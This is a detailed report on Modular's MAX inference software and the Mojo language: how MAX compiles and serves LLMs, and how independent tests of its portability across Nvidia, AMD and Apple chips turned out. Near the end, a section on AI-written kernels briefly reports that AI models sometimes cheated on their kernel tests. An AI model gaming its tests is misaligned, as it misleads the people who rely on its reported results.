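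A CPU is often fast enough for a model that sorts photos or flags spam, because the model runs only once per input. A large language model (LLM), the kind that powers chatbots, generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and runs in full for each one. Demand for LLMs grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when Modular was less than a year old.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which Modular uses in many of its examples, shows why generating text quickly is hard for a CPU. The model consists of about 8 billion numbers, which take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The chip has to read nearly all of them from memory for every new token, so generating 50 tokens a second for one user means reading about 800 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 GPU can read its memory about twice that fast, but the main memory in most servers is too slow.

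Processing the user's prompt requires less reading from memory but far more arithmetic. Each token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition for every number in the model. A 1,000-token prompt therefore takes about 16 trillion operations before the first word of the answer appears.

Lattner told Latent Space that Modular spent part of its second year building a framework for CPUs that could beat OpenVINO, Intel's inference software. The team then turned to GPUs and also took on LLM serving, because it wanted to test its GPU work against a very hard benchmark.

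LLMs also changed what serving software had to do. Modular's 2023 engine relied on other companies' servers to handle incoming requests. An LLM server has to store intermediate results for each conversation and decide after every step which requests to run next. These jobs depend closely on the GPU's memory and kernels, which gave Modular a reason to write its own serving layer. Modular argued in *Introducing MAX 24.6* (2024) that generative AI needed new work at every level, from GPU programming up to serving.

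The change weakened one of Modular's original promises, that developers could run their existing PyTorch models at full speed without changing any code. Modular's engineers rebuilt popular LLMs in the company's own Python interface to make them fast. MAX could also serve many other LLMs from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but it ran these in PyTorch, one operation at a time. Modular recommended the PyTorch option for experiments and its own versions for heavy use.

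### From one Nvidia GPU to AMD and Apple

On 17 December 2024 Modular released MAX 24.6, which included a preview of support for four Nvidia GPUs, the A100, A10, L4 and L40. By then Modular had dropped its plan to build on CUDA. It had written all the GPU kernels in Mojo, and the software ran without Nvidia's CUDA toolkit. A new Python program, MAX Serve, accepted requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so developers could switch an existing chat application to it with few changes.

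The preview had large gaps, and Modular's release notes, *v24.6 (2024-12-17)* (2024), list several. MAX could use only one GPU at a time. It did not support function calling, which lets a model use outside software, and it ignored the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are. It could run on Nvidia's H100, but without kernels tuned for that chip.

Modular filled many of these gaps over the following months, with a new release about every six weeks. By June 2025 MAX supported function calling and Nvidia's H100. On 10 June Modular (2025) announced general availability on AMD's MI300 and MI325 GPUs and a partnership with AMD. Customers could now download a single container, which packages a program with everything it needs, and run it on either Nvidia or AMD chips. Modular (2025) included AMD support in version 25.4 on 18 June and wrote that switching chips required no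 code changes. Version 25.6, released on 22 September, extended support to Nvidia's B200, AMD's MI355X and Apple's GPUs, according to Modular (2025).

Also on 10 June 2025, Modular introduced Mammoth, which manages many models across a cluster of machines. Modular's *Introducing Mammoth* (2025) called the release a public preview. In early 2026, however, Modular's documentation page *Mammoth* offered the software only to selected "design partners" in an early-access programme. By May 2026, Dakkak's *The Modular Platform* (2026) was presenting the company's hosted service, Modular Cloud, as the outer layer of its products, where Mammoth had been a year earlier.

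Version 26.1, released on 29 January 2026, was aimed mainly at model developers. It let them run operations one at a time and inspect the results, as in PyTorch, then compile the finished model to run faster. According to Modular, version 26.2 added image generation in March.

### How MAX prepares a model

When a company starts MAX to run Llama 3.1 8B on its own GPU, MAX reads the name of the model's architecture from a small configuration file that comes with the model. Modular's *Model pipeline* explains that MAX looks up this name in a registry, finds the matching implementation, downloads the model's numbers (its weights) and compiles the model. Because the weights are separate from the implementation, Modular's code for Llama also works for more than 20,000 variants that other people have trained.

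The implementation describes the model as a graph. Each node is an operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and the links are the matrices that pass from one operation to the next. At this stage MAX records the size and number format of each matrix but doesn't calculate anything. It can leave a size open, such as the length of a prompt. PyTorch normally runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Modular's *Graph overview* argues that this is convenient for research but leaves less room to optimise the model as a whole.

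MAX's graph compiler then translates the graph through a series of MLIR dialects. *MAX's JIT Graph Compiler* (Boulala, 2025), a talk by a Modular engineer, describes the main steps. The compiler first reduces the model to a set of 135 basic operations and works out the sizes of the matrices. It then fuses neighbouring operations, plans where in memory each result will go, and compiles the kernels for the chip in the machine.

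Boulala showed how fusion works with three operations:

```
C   = matmul(A, B)
D   = C + bias
out = relu(D)
```

The last one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If C has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 32-bit numbers, it takes 67 megabytes. Three separate kernels would write C, read it back, write D, read it back and write the result, which moves about 336 megabytes. A fused kernel writes only the 67-megabyte result.

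Modular's kernel for matrix multiplication makes this possible by leaving the last step open. Each time it finishes a number, it passes the number and its position to a small function that the graph compiler supplies. Without fusion, that function just stores the number. In this example it does all the remaining work (simplified):

```mojo
def output_lambda(position, value):
    out[position] = max(value + bias, 0)
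```

An engineer therefore writes the matrix multiplication once, and the compiler can attach the simple operations that come before or after it in a particular model. The compiler does this without reading the kernel's code, using only the declaration that lists the kernel's inputs and outputs.

A Modular employee compared this design with its rivals in the forum thread *The difference between the rmo dialect and the mo dialect*. People write MAX's kernels by hand and the compiler joins them, whereas XLA generates many kernels itself. Boulala described a trade-off. Handwritten kernels can reach the chip's full speed and behave predictably, but engineers cannot write one for every case. Compilers cover far more cases, but their code is usually slower and the results are sometimes unpredictable. In MAX, engineers write the difficult kernels and the compiler handles the many ways of combining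 them.

The drawback of that choice is that the compiler cannot reorganise kernels it does not inspect. In October 2025, Boulala said future work included new kinds of fusion and "megakernels", which combine many operations in one very large kernel.

### How MAX answers a chat request

A user types "Explain how neural networks work". A tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens and gives each a number. MAX Serve batches the request with other users' requests, and the GPU runs the model on all the prompt's tokens at once. This phase, called prefill, ends with the first token of the answer.

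In each layer of the model, every token produces three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. The model compares the query of token t with the keys of all tokens up to t and uses the results to mix their values:

output(t) = w(t,1)·v(1) + w(t,2)·v(2) + … + w(t,t)·v(t)

The weight w(t,i) is larger when query t matches key i more closely, and the weights add up to 1. This operation is called attention. The keys and values of earlier tokens never change, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the server would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

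The cache saves arithmetic but takes up a lot of memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value contains 128 numbers of two bytes, so the cache takes up 131,072 bytes per token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens needs about half a gigabyte, and a busy server handles many conversations at once.

Early servers wasted much of this memory by reserving space for the longest possible answer. MAX divides the cache into blocks, each typically holding 16 or 32 tokens, and assigns a new block only when a conversation needs one. It can also share blocks between requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions to its chatbot. Kermani (2025) announced both techniques in February 2025 in *Paged Attention & Prefix Caching Now Available in MAX Serve*, crediting the block system to vLLM and the sharing of common beginnings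 to SGLang.

Decoding follows prefill and produces the rest of the answer. At each step, the model scores every possible next token, and a sampler picks one. MAX adds the new key and value to the cache and repeats the step until the answer is complete.

Batching makes decoding much more efficient. If the GPU works on 32 requests together, it reads the 16 gigabytes of weights once and gets 32 tokens instead of one. With continuous batching, the requests do not have to start or finish together. When one answer ends after 20 tokens and another continues to 500, a waiting request takes the place of the first.

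A cluster manager such as Mammoth assigns each request to one of many machines. Ordinary web traffic can go to any free server, but a follow-up question should go to the machine that already stores the conversation's cache, because any other machine would have to process the conversation from the start. Mammoth's router therefore routes requests based on what each machine has cached and how busy it is. When describing Modular Cloud in 2026, Modular likewise argued that GPU machines are not interchangeable.

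Mammoth can also run prefill and decoding on different machines. Prefill is limited mainly by how fast a chip calculates and decoding by how fast it reads memory, so each phase can run on hardware that suits it. An example in Modular's *Disaggregated inference with Mammoth* uses two machines for prefill and one for decoding, with two GPUs each. The prefill machine has to send its cache to the decoding machine, about 131 megabytes for a 1,000-token prompt to Llama 3.1 8B. The main benefits of the split are shorter waits and being able to expand each phase separately. Modular notes that it does not raise total output by itself.

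Modular presented support for mixed clusters as Mammoth's main selling point. In its hypothetical example, a media company runs urgent work on new Nvidia GPUs and tags its archive on cheaper AMD chips, and Mammoth shifts the load as demand changes. Modular wrote in August 2025 that a partner, the San Francisco Compute Company, was using Mammoth in production for large batches of requests that do not need immediate answers.

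### What a new accelerator requires

Much of this process is the same on every chip. The table shows which parts of MAX would have to change to add a new accelerator.

| Part of MAX | Work for a new accelerator |
|---|---|
| Request handling, tokenizer and batching | Little or none |
| Model graphs and fusion of operations | Little, if the chip can use similar kernels |
| Simple kernels, such as addition | Recompile the existing Mojo code |
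| Matrix multiplication and attention kernels | Write and tune new versions for the chip |
| Mojo compiler | Add a back end that produces the chip's instructions |
| Runtime and driver code | Reserve memory on the chip, move data and start kernels |

A Modular employee explained the kernel part in another forum thread, *MAX 26.1*. The graph compiler passes information about the chip to the Mojo compiler, which uses it to choose among the branches in each kernel. One branch may be for CPUs, another for all GPUs, and a third only for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Modular's engineers find good tile sizes by testing each chip in advance, so MAX does not search for them while it compiles a customer's model.

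If a kernel has no branch for a chip, compilation usually stops with an error. Several users had asked for a slow but general version as a fallback, and the employee said that Modular would welcome one but had not got round to writing it. When Modular has no fast kernel, developers can also call the chipmaker's library, such as cuBLAS on Nvidia's GPUs. This helps, but the speed then depends on the chipmaker's software again.

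Lattner said that Modular added support for the H100 in less than two months, including a new version of a demanding attention kernel. An outside contributor added support for Nvidia's older Turing GPUs, which Modular had not considered a priority. Both cases support the claim that adding a new chip takes much less work than building a new software stack. But they are easy cases, because Modular already had a back end for Nvidia's GPUs, which share a basic design.

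AMD's GPUs were a harder test because they needed a new back end and many new kernels, though they run threads in lockstep as Nvidia's do. Google's TPU has no such threads, so its kernels would need a different structure. Lattner (2025) conceded in *How is Modular Democratizing AI Compute?* that Modular had designed its software for custom chips but "still needs to prove that". He invited chipmakers to get in touch and said the company had not yet worked out the details of how they would take part.

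### MAX compared with vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang are the main open-source systems for serving LLMs, and both have roots at the University of California, Berkeley. A chat request takes a similar path through them. *The Life of a Request Inside vLLM* describes the same kind of continuous batching, in which requests enter and leave the batch between steps. Since Modular took paged caching from vLLM and prefix caching from SGLang, its serving layer is not what sets MAX apart.

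The larger difference is in the software underneath. vLLM and SGLang use PyTorch and kernels from several sources, including Nvidia's libraries and Triton, so their developers can adopt a faster kernel from Nvidia or a university group without writing it themselves. MAX has its own compiler, runtime and kernels, which Modular designed to work together. That helps with fusion and means MAX needs neither PyTorch nor the CUDA toolkit for the models Modular has rebuilt.

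One practical result is a smaller download. In December 2024 Modular said its uncompressed container was under 3.7 gigabytes, compared with 10.6 for vLLM's. Without PyTorch, Modular's container shrank to 2.83 gigabytes. A small container helps a company start extra servers quickly when traffic rises, although each server still has to load the model's weights, which are 16 gigabytes even for Llama 3.1 8B.

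The projects also differ in how they choose what to support. Lattner told Latent Space that vLLM was a huge community that said yes to many things, and that its demonstrations often failed on non-Nvidia chips despite a long list of supported hardware. He considered SGLang more focused and closer to Modular's approach of doing a few things well. These are a competitor's opinions, and he gave no figures for how often vLLM failed. He also called vLLM "a great project" and said he did not expect everyone to abandon it overnight.

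In June 2025, Lattner said that MAX was "not as good" as vLLM because it lacked some features and ran only on Nvidia and AMD hardware. He said vLLM also supported Google's TPUs and Amazon's Inferentia chips, though unevenly.

Models could be a bigger obstacle than chips. Modular had more than 500 in its catalogue by mid-2025, enough for most common uses. A company with an unusual model had to rebuild it with MAX's Python interface, convert the weights and connect it to the serving system. Lattner compares the interface to a simple PyTorch, but vLLM's developers write their models in PyTorch itself, which is closer to the code most researchers publish. A company that moved to MAX also depended on one start-up for most fixes and new features, whereas many organisations support vLLM.

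Leaving MAX was easier than these differences suggest. MAX and vLLM both accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a company using a standard model could test one against the other without rewriting its application. With version 25.5 in August 2025, Modular announced that developers could also use a MAX graph inside a PyTorch program, which let them try its software on one part of a model. Leaving was harder for companies that had written their own Mojo kernels, because vLLM could not use those kernels directly.

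### Open and closed code before the sale

When Modular announced MAX in December 2023, it planned a free Developer Edition for non-commercial use and a paid Enterprise Edition for businesses. But by June 2025, Lattner said, anyone could download MAX and run it on thousands of GPUs for free.

Modular published MAX's source code in stages. It already had example models on GitHub, and in May 2025 it opened the CPU and GPU kernels, according to Modular's *v25.4 (2025-06-18)* (2025). In June it reported a total of more than 450,000 lines of kernel and serving code and began accepting outside contributions to the kernels. It released the Python interface for building graphs in August. Plushcap, a site that summarises technology companies' blogs, reports that Modular had chosen the Apache 2.0 licence for the parts of MAX it planned to open. That licence lets anyone use, change and sell the code.

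The graph compiler, the runtime and the hardware back ends remained closed source until October 2026, after the sale to Qualcomm. The Mojo compiler was also closed source at the time of the sale, so users could change a published kernel but needed Modular's free tools to recompile it.

Lattner nevertheless told Latent Space that MAX was "more open source" than vLLM, because vLLM relied on Nvidia's compiled kernels, whose code outsiders cannot read. He had a point about the kernels, since programmers could study how Modular multiplied matrices on an H100 but not how cuBLAS did. But MAX users who found a fault in the graph compiler had to report it to Modular and wait, while vLLM users could fix faults in PyTorch or Triton themselves.

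The closed parts mattered even more to chipmakers. A company with a new accelerator could read Modular's kernels for Nvidia and AMD and write its own versions in Mojo, but it needed Modular's help to add the back end and runtime code for its chip. The chipmakers Lattner hoped to attract would therefore have depended on Modular's engineers and priorities.

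## How the portability claim held up in tests, 2025 and 2026

### Three claims and the evidence each one needs

Modular's promise of hardware portability contained several claims, and testing one gives little evidence about the others. The simplest claim is that the same code runs on chips from different makers. A tester can check this by compiling one unchanged program for each chip and confirming that the answers are correct.

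Modular also claimed that its code runs about as fast as the chipmakers' own software. A fair test compares its speed with that of a well-tuned library, such as Nvidia's cuBLAS, using the same operation, chip and number format. Finally, Modular claimed that supporting a new chip takes little work. The evidence for that would be a record of how long engineers spent and how much code they changed, preferably for a chip unlike any they had supported before.

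Portable code can still be too slow to use. In September 2025, Dakkak, Liu and Wang (2025) wrote in *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell*, a series on Modular's blog, that their first kernel, four lines of Mojo, multiplied matrices correctly on Nvidia's newest GPU but ran at 0.3 per cent of the speed of cuBLAS.

### Matching Nvidia's library on Blackwell

The rest of the four-part series describes how Modular's engineers closed that gap. They multiplied 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on the B200, a data-centre GPU of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. *Matrix Multiplication on Blackwell* (Taha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists the speed after each change.

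| Change to the kernel | Trillion operations per second | Share of cuBLAS's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple kernel without tensor cores | 5.6 | 0.3% |
| Use the tensor cores | 155.0 | 8.8% |
| Rearrange the tiles in fast memory | 295.6 | 16.8% |
| Copy data with Nvidia's dedicated memory engine | 293.6 | 16.7% |
| Let pairs of processors work on one tile | 360.2 | 20.4% |
| Load the next tiles during the calculation | 1,429.6 | 81.1% |
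| Write out results in overlapping halves | 1,493.0 | 84.7% |
| Let Blackwell's own scheduler hand out the tiles | 1,772.9 | 100.6% |

Using the tensor cores made the kernel almost 28 times as fast. The next-largest gain, about fourfold, came from loading the next tiles while the tensor cores processed the current ones. Overlapping work like this is common on all GPUs, but the engineers did it with circuits that only Nvidia's chips have. The last step depends on a scheduler that Nvidia introduced with Blackwell.

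The winning figure applies to one size of matrix. At 8,192 rows and columns, the same kernel ran at about 90 per cent of cuBLAS's speed, and the engineers then changed the order of the tiles so that neighbouring processors could reuse more data. Real models rarely multiply square matrices. Serving Google's Gemma 3 27B, for example, involves multiplying a 512 by 5,376 matrix by a 5,376 by 8,192 one. With the tile size from the blog series, the work splits into 128 pieces, which leaves 20 of the B200's 148 processors idle. Slightly narrower tiles give 148 pieces, one for each processor. Because tile size is a compile-time parameter in Mojo, the engineers could use a tool to try many values. They reported that MAX then matched the best existing software on Gemma 3's matrices or beat it by up to 6 per cent.

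Modular published the code, so anyone with a B200 can check the kernels. Outsiders also came close to cuBLAS's speed without Mojo. A developer who blogs as gau-nernst reached 98 per cent of it at the same matrix size in ordinary CUDA C++, and *Outperforming cuBLAS on NVFP4*, a blog post by another kernel programmer, lists Modular's team and several individuals as having matched or beaten the library on Blackwell. Modular had therefore shown that Mojo gives programmers enough control to reach full speed on Nvidia's hardware, but not that they need Mojo to do it.

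### One comparison on AMD's MI355X

AMD's MI355X competed with Blackwell. In late August 2025, AMD and TensorWave, a cloud company that rents out AMD chips, asked Modular to demonstrate MAX on it in mid-September. *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives enough figures for a matrix multiplication to work through the calculation.

Both matrices had 8,192 rows and columns. Each of the 8,192² numbers in the result takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, so the whole job takes

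2 × 8,192³ ≈ 1.1 trillion operations.

Modular's existing AMD kernel ran at 1,202 trillion operations per second and took about 0.91 milliseconds. AMD's hipBLASLt, the fastest library the engineers could find, ran at 1,561 trillion and took 0.70 milliseconds. The unmodified Mojo code thus ran at 77 per cent of the speed of AMD's library on a chip its programmers had never used. After some hours of adjusting parameters, the engineers got it to 1,610 trillion operations per second, 3 per cent faster than AMD's library, and cut the time to 0.68 milliseconds.

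An outside result makes the figure plausible. *HipKittens*, a paper on a rival set of tools for writing AMD kernels, also reports 1,610 trillion operations per second for its own C++ kernel, using 16-bit numbers on the same chip and at the same matrix size.

The 3 per cent matters little to a user. If a model spends half its time on matrix multiplication, a kernel that finishes 3 per cent sooner shortens the total by about 1.5 per cent. Yet by the end of the two weeks, according to Sharpe and colleagues, MAX served models up to 2.2 times as fast as AMD's own version of vLLM. Since Modular's matrix kernels run about as fast as AMD's, a lead that large must come from other parts of the software, such as attention, fusion or the way MAX batches requests, or from weaknesses in the version of vLLM that Modular tested. Modular attributed the gains to both its kernels and the rest of its software,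 without saying how much each contributed.

### Serving tests against vLLM

Modular had made similar comparisons when it announced AMD support in June 2025. It reported up to 53 per cent more output than vLLM on AMD's MI300X for work dominated by long prompts, and up to 32 per cent more when long answers dominated. It said the models included Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral Small 24B, all with 16-bit numbers. Elsewhere it gave the baseline as vLLM version 0.9.1.

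"Up to" means these are the best results in each group. Modular also chose the models, the request lengths and the settings, and its engineers knew more about tuning MAX than about tuning vLLM. A lead over one version of vLLM can shrink or disappear within months, because its developers keep improving it. *Following the Bottleneck* (2026), from the vLLM project, describes how they were still making it faster on the MI355X a year later. Choosing different kernel settings for large and small batches raised output by 8 to 9 per cent in one configuration of the model MiniMax M3.

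With version 25.6 in September 2025, Modular went further and compared MAX on AMD's MI355X with vLLM on Nvidia's B200. Modular reported clear gains for the AMD system and published a script so that others could repeat the test. A buyer choosing between two complete systems may find this useful, but it says little about Modular's software because the test changes the chip and the software together. The result is a product of two ratios:

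(MAX on MI355X ÷ vLLM on B200) = (MAX ÷ vLLM, both on MI355X) × (MI355X ÷ B200, both with vLLM)

Only the first ratio on the right measures what Modular added, and the other can be large. The testing firm Signal65 ran vLLM on both chips for *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026). The MI355X was 1.27 times as fast as the B200 with the model Qwen3-Next-80B, but only 0.86 times as fast with Kimi-K2.6 until many users sent requests at once. If MAX were 20 per cent faster than vLLM on the AMD chip, the combined comparison would show a lead of 52 per cent with Qwen3-Next-80B and 3 per cent with Kimi-K2.6 at lower loads, although Modular's contribution was the same. Signal65's results are not neutral either, since TensorWave provided the AMD hardware.

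Few outsiders have published comparisons of MAX and vLLM with full results. One user, who posted on Modular's forum under the title *Inference performance issue*, ran Llama 3.1 8B with both systems on an Nvidia H100, which MAX had supported for months. MAX 25.6 produced 800 tokens per second and vLLM about 1,324. MAX also took 40 milliseconds to produce its first token, twice as long as vLLM. The user had kept the default settings and wondered whether something was missing. The first person to reply pointed to Modular's benchmarking guide and asked for the exact command. This single test shows how MAX performed for one user without tuning, but it is little evidence of what MAX can do after tuning.

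Modular also cited a customer's results in slides for the 2026 MLSys conference. It reported that the healthcare company Hippocratic AI had cut its average response time by 22 per cent after switching to MAX, and that the slowest responses had improved by 30 per cent. Hippocratic AI presumably tested MAX carefully before using it for live conversations with patients. But Modular compared MAX with unnamed "existing solutions", so nobody else can repeat the measurement.

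A stronger test would come from a third party that runs current versions of every system on the same machines. SemiAnalysis does this on a large scale. Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) introduced its benchmark in *InferenceMAX* as a way to track software that changes daily, such as SGLang, vLLM and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM. For the second version, SemiAnalysis used close to 1,000 GPUs from Nvidia and AMD and measured the trade-off between total output and the speed each user sees. This matters because a server can usually raise its total output by making each user wait longer, and the wait doesn't show up in a single throughput figure.

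### Science kernels on Nvidia and AMD

The most thorough independent test of Mojo came from researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and the University of Tennessee, who wanted to know whether scientists could use the language to write one kernel for both Nvidia and AMD GPUs. For *Mojo* (2025), Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues rewrote four standard test programs in Mojo and ran the same code on Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300A. They compared it with CUDA on the H100 and with HIP on the MI300A.

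The programs put different kinds of strain on a GPU:

- The seven-point stencil updates every cell of a three-dimensional grid from its own value and those of its six neighbours, as in a simulation of spreading heat. Its speed depends on memory.
- BabelStream copies, scales and adds long lists of numbers, and also multiplies two lists entry by entry and sums the products (a dot product). It too depends on memory.
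- miniBUDE estimates how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein, which takes a great deal of arithmetic and little memory traffic.
- Hartree–Fock approximates the behaviour of electrons in a group of atoms. Many threads add to the same entries of a matrix, so they need atomic operations, which make threads take turns when they update the same number.

The researchers ran each test at least 100 times and did not tune the Mojo code for either chip. The table gives Mojo's speed as a percentage of the speed of the chipmaker's language.

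| Workload | Nvidia H100, against CUDA | AMD MI300A, against HIP |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil | 82–87% | 100% |
| BabelStream, four simple operations | 101–102% | 100% |
| BabelStream, dot product | 78% | 100% |
| miniBUDE | 59–82% | 38% |
| Hartree–Fock, 64 to 256 atoms | 233–252% | under 1% |
| Hartree–Fock, 1,024 atoms | 2% | no Mojo result |

Mojo did well in tests limited by memory speed. It matched HIP in every such test on AMD's chip and slightly beat CUDA in the simple list operations. Nvidia's profiling tool showed that the stencil was slower on the H100 because Mojo's compiled code used 24 registers (the small, very fast storage slots in a processor) per thread, compared with CUDA's 21, and used the caches less efficiently. The dot product was slower because the CUDA version picks its block size by a rule made for Nvidia's chips. The researchers had written the Mojo version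 as a compromise between both makers' chips, so this slowdown was a direct result of making the code portable.

Mojo's lack of a "fast-math" option slowed it on the arithmetic-heavy miniBUDE. The option lets CUDA and HIP compilers reorder and approximate calculations for speed. On the H100, Mojo's speed generally fell between CUDA's with the option and without it. On AMD's chip, Mojo was slower than HIP even when HIP ran without fast-math, so the missing option explains only part of the gap.

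Hartree–Fock gave the strangest results. On the H100, Mojo was faster than CUDA with 256 atoms (187 milliseconds against 472) but far slower with 1,024 atoms and more functions per atom (147 seconds against less than three). On the MI300A, Mojo needed 25 seconds for a calculation that HIP finished in 0.18. Godoy and colleagues traced the slowdown on AMD to atomic operations and suspected an unusual case that Modular's compiler did not yet handle well. They left the Nvidia results for further study.

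They also averaged each program's results into a portability score, but warned that it could mislead. Hartree–Fock scored 0.92, the same as the stencil, because its very good Nvidia results offset its very poor AMD ones. A harmonic mean, which a single very slow result pulls down sharply, would put Hartree–Fock below 0.02. That better reflects the portability of a program that ran 140 times slower on one of the two chips.

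The study supports the claim that one Mojo program can run on both makers' chips, but it supports the speed claim only for some kinds of work. The researchers used a Mojo build from June 2025, the month Modular announced general availability on AMD's GPUs, and they expected Mojo to improve, particularly on AMD. The programs they tested differ from AI models, which rely on matrix multiplication and attention, the kernels Modular mainly focused on.

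### An AMD attention kernel at half speed

*HipKittens* tested one of those AI kernels. On 6 November 2025, three weeks after Modular published its account of the MI355X work, the researchers ran Modular's own attention benchmark on that chip with the latest test version of Modular's software. The Mojo kernel reached about half the speed of the best kernels. It had bank conflicts, which occur when several threads access different data in the same bank of the GPU's fast shared memory and have to take turns.

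AMD's chips make such conflicts hard to avoid. On Nvidia's GPUs, all the matrix instructions arrange their data in the same basic pattern, so a programmer can find one conflict-free layout and reuse it. On AMD's, the layout depends on the instruction, and the threads access memory in an order that AMD had not documented. The *HipKittens* team had to write a program to work out the order.

The researchers had reasons to look for weaknesses in other tools, since they were presenting their own and several worked for AMD. But they named the benchmark, the date and the measuring command, so Modular or anyone else could repeat the test. Their result shows that one kernel can be excellent on a new chip while another reaches only half the speed the chip allows, so it does not contradict Modular's figures for matrix multiplication.

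Evidence from 2026 is thinner. A paper on financial computing, *Mojo* (2026), puts Mojo within 10 to 20 per cent of hand-tuned C++ or CUDA, but it calibrates its comparison using published benchmarks that include Modular's own, so it adds little independent support. *Cross-Platform Fused MoE Dispatch in Triton* (2026) presents a kernel, written entirely in Triton, for models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks. Triton is a competing portable kernel language that Lattner had criticised for losing speed. At batch sizes typical of serving, the kernel ran at 89 to 131 per cent of the speed of a library optimised for CUDA, and the same code also worked on AMD's MI300X. Triton, like Mojo, could therefore compete with CUDA code on some important kernels.

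### How much code still belongs to one chip

Modular has advertised its inference platform as the only one that can serve every model on either maker's GPUs with a single container and unchanged code. Customers who download MAX and start a supported model don't need to change anything between chips, but the engineers who write the kernels have to change a lot.

A series of posts from 2026 gives the clearest account of the work. In one of them, *Structured Mojo Kernels Part 4*, Riccardi (2026) compared the two chips for which Modular had published its best results.

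| Feature | Nvidia B200 | AMD MI355X |
|---|---|---|
| Threads that move in lockstep | 32 | 64 |
| Registers | The kernel can shift them between groups of threads | Every group gets an equal share |
| Storage for running totals of a matrix product | Dedicated memory | Registers |
| Coordination between threads | Hardware barriers that track arriving data | Simple barriers and counters |
| Shared memory per processor | 228 KB | 160 KB |

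The difference in how Nvidia and AMD chips allocate registers is enough to rule out using the same design on both. A fast Nvidia kernel has some groups of threads that only load data and others that only calculate. The loading groups need few registers, and Nvidia's chips can reassign the rest to the calculating groups. AMD's chips cannot, which leaves less room for the tile being calculated. On AMD's MI355X, *HipKittens* measured 1,278 trillion operations per second for the best version with separate loading groups and 1,610 trillion for a version without them.

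Modular's AMD kernel therefore uses a "ping-pong" pattern, which *HipKittens* also recommends. The kernel splits eight groups of threads into two sets. One set calculates while the other loads the next tiles, and then they swap. Because every group both loads and calculates, no registers sit idle for long.

To keep such differences contained, Riccardi and his colleagues split each kernel into components for moving data, coordinating the threads and doing the arithmetic. Kernels for both makers' chips use the same types to describe tiles, the same way of cutting up the matrices and the same system of compile-time settings, but programmers write separate versions of the components for each kind of chip. Riccardi's summary is more modest than Modular's advertising: "Portability means progressive specialization, not source compatibility."

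Modular measured the benefits of this structure mostly within one chip family. Riccardi (2026), in *Structured Mojo Kernels Part 1*, reported that the structure cut the code for matrix multiplication on Blackwell from 14,683 lines to 7,634 with no loss of speed. A kernel for convolution, an operation common in image models, then took about 130 new lines, compared with about 870 in CUTLASS, Nvidia's library of kernel-building parts. These savings came from reusing code between operations on the same Nvidia GPU. In April 2026 Modular still listed a single matrix kernel for both makers' chips as future work, and Riccardi expected its first version to be slower than the specialised ones.

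These line counts also cast doubt on an earlier claim by Sharpe and colleagues that 99.9 per cent of Modular's software did not depend on the chip. Even after the cut, the codebase would need more than seven million lines for the Blackwell matrix code alone to make up only 0.1 per cent of it. The kernel and serving code that Modular had published by mid-2025 came to about 450,000 lines. The 99.9 per cent figure makes more sense as an estimate of how little of the software changed between AMD's previous chips and the MI355X.

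### Two weeks for a new AMD chip

The MI355X is also Modular's best-documented case of supporting new hardware. Before the engineers had access to the chip, they generated code for it and checked that the compiler chose the right instructions. On 1 September 2025 they logged in to TensorWave's machines for the first time, installed the ordinary release and found that MAX could already serve models. (Modular's announcement of version 25.6 gives the date as 5 September.) Profiling then showed that matrix multiplication was the main bottleneck.

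Two engineers made the changes for the new chip in two weeks, though one took a holiday during that time, and submitted them in 20 small sets. The kernel they had to adapt was only about 500 lines long. They allowed larger tiles, because the new chip had 160 kilobytes of shared memory per processor instead of 64, and added support for its new instructions for loading and converting numbers. MAX used the chip's larger main memory without any change.

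*HipKittens* notes that programmers took two years after the release of Nvidia's H100 to publish open-source attention kernels that ran at full speed on it. Modular took only two weeks, but the two periods measure different things. Modular's engineers started with working kernels for the MI300 and MI325, which are closely related to the new chip, and had already spent years on the underlying compiler. Their two weeks also ended with a successful demonstration, when not every kernel was fast, as the attention result from November shows.

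The case supports a narrower version of Modular's claim, that moving to the next chip in a family it already supports takes weeks. Apple's GPUs, which Modular added in the same month, were a bigger step, and support for them began at a much lower level. Mac users could at first try seven of Modular's programming exercises but could not yet run complete generative models. The hardest test of whether Modular's design reduces the work would be a chip that works quite differently from a GPU, such as Google's TPU, and Modular published no comparable record for one before the sale.

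### Kernels written by AI agents

The argument for a portable layer depends on expert kernel programmers being scarce and slow. If an AI agent can write a fast kernel for any chip overnight, a company could order a separate version for each one. It would then have less reason to adopt a new language designed to make separate versions unnecessary.

The evidence for this objection grew quickly. In November 2025 *HipKittens* reported that kernels written by AI showed "early promise", but that models struggled with new hardware features and sometimes cheated on their tests. Nine months later, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reported on general-purpose coding agents that wrote kernels for Nvidia's B200, including for sparse attention and other demanding parts of recent language models. The agents started with a PyTorch version of each operation, a benchmark and a short set of instructions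 on optimising CUDA. They wrote, debugged and tuned all the code without human edits, using about 1.9 billion tokens. The kernels were substantially faster than the PyTorch versions and passed a benchmark that checks correctness before it counts speed.

Agents have also moved beyond single kernels. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes VibeTensor, a PyTorch-style library that agents produced under general human guidance, along with the software that runs it on Nvidia GPUs. Translating whole projects from one programming system to another is harder. The main obstacles, according to the survey, are build systems and dependencies between files. Agents have been improving fast at engineering problems of this kind.

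Lattner's nearest published reply is *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), an essay about a different program, a C compiler written by Anthropic's Claude. He called the compiler real progress but found nothing new in its design, which followed LLVM and other existing compilers. He concluded that AI makes code easy to write and translate, so good abstractions become the scarce resource. He also argued that agents easily extend well-structured software but turn badly structured software into a mess.

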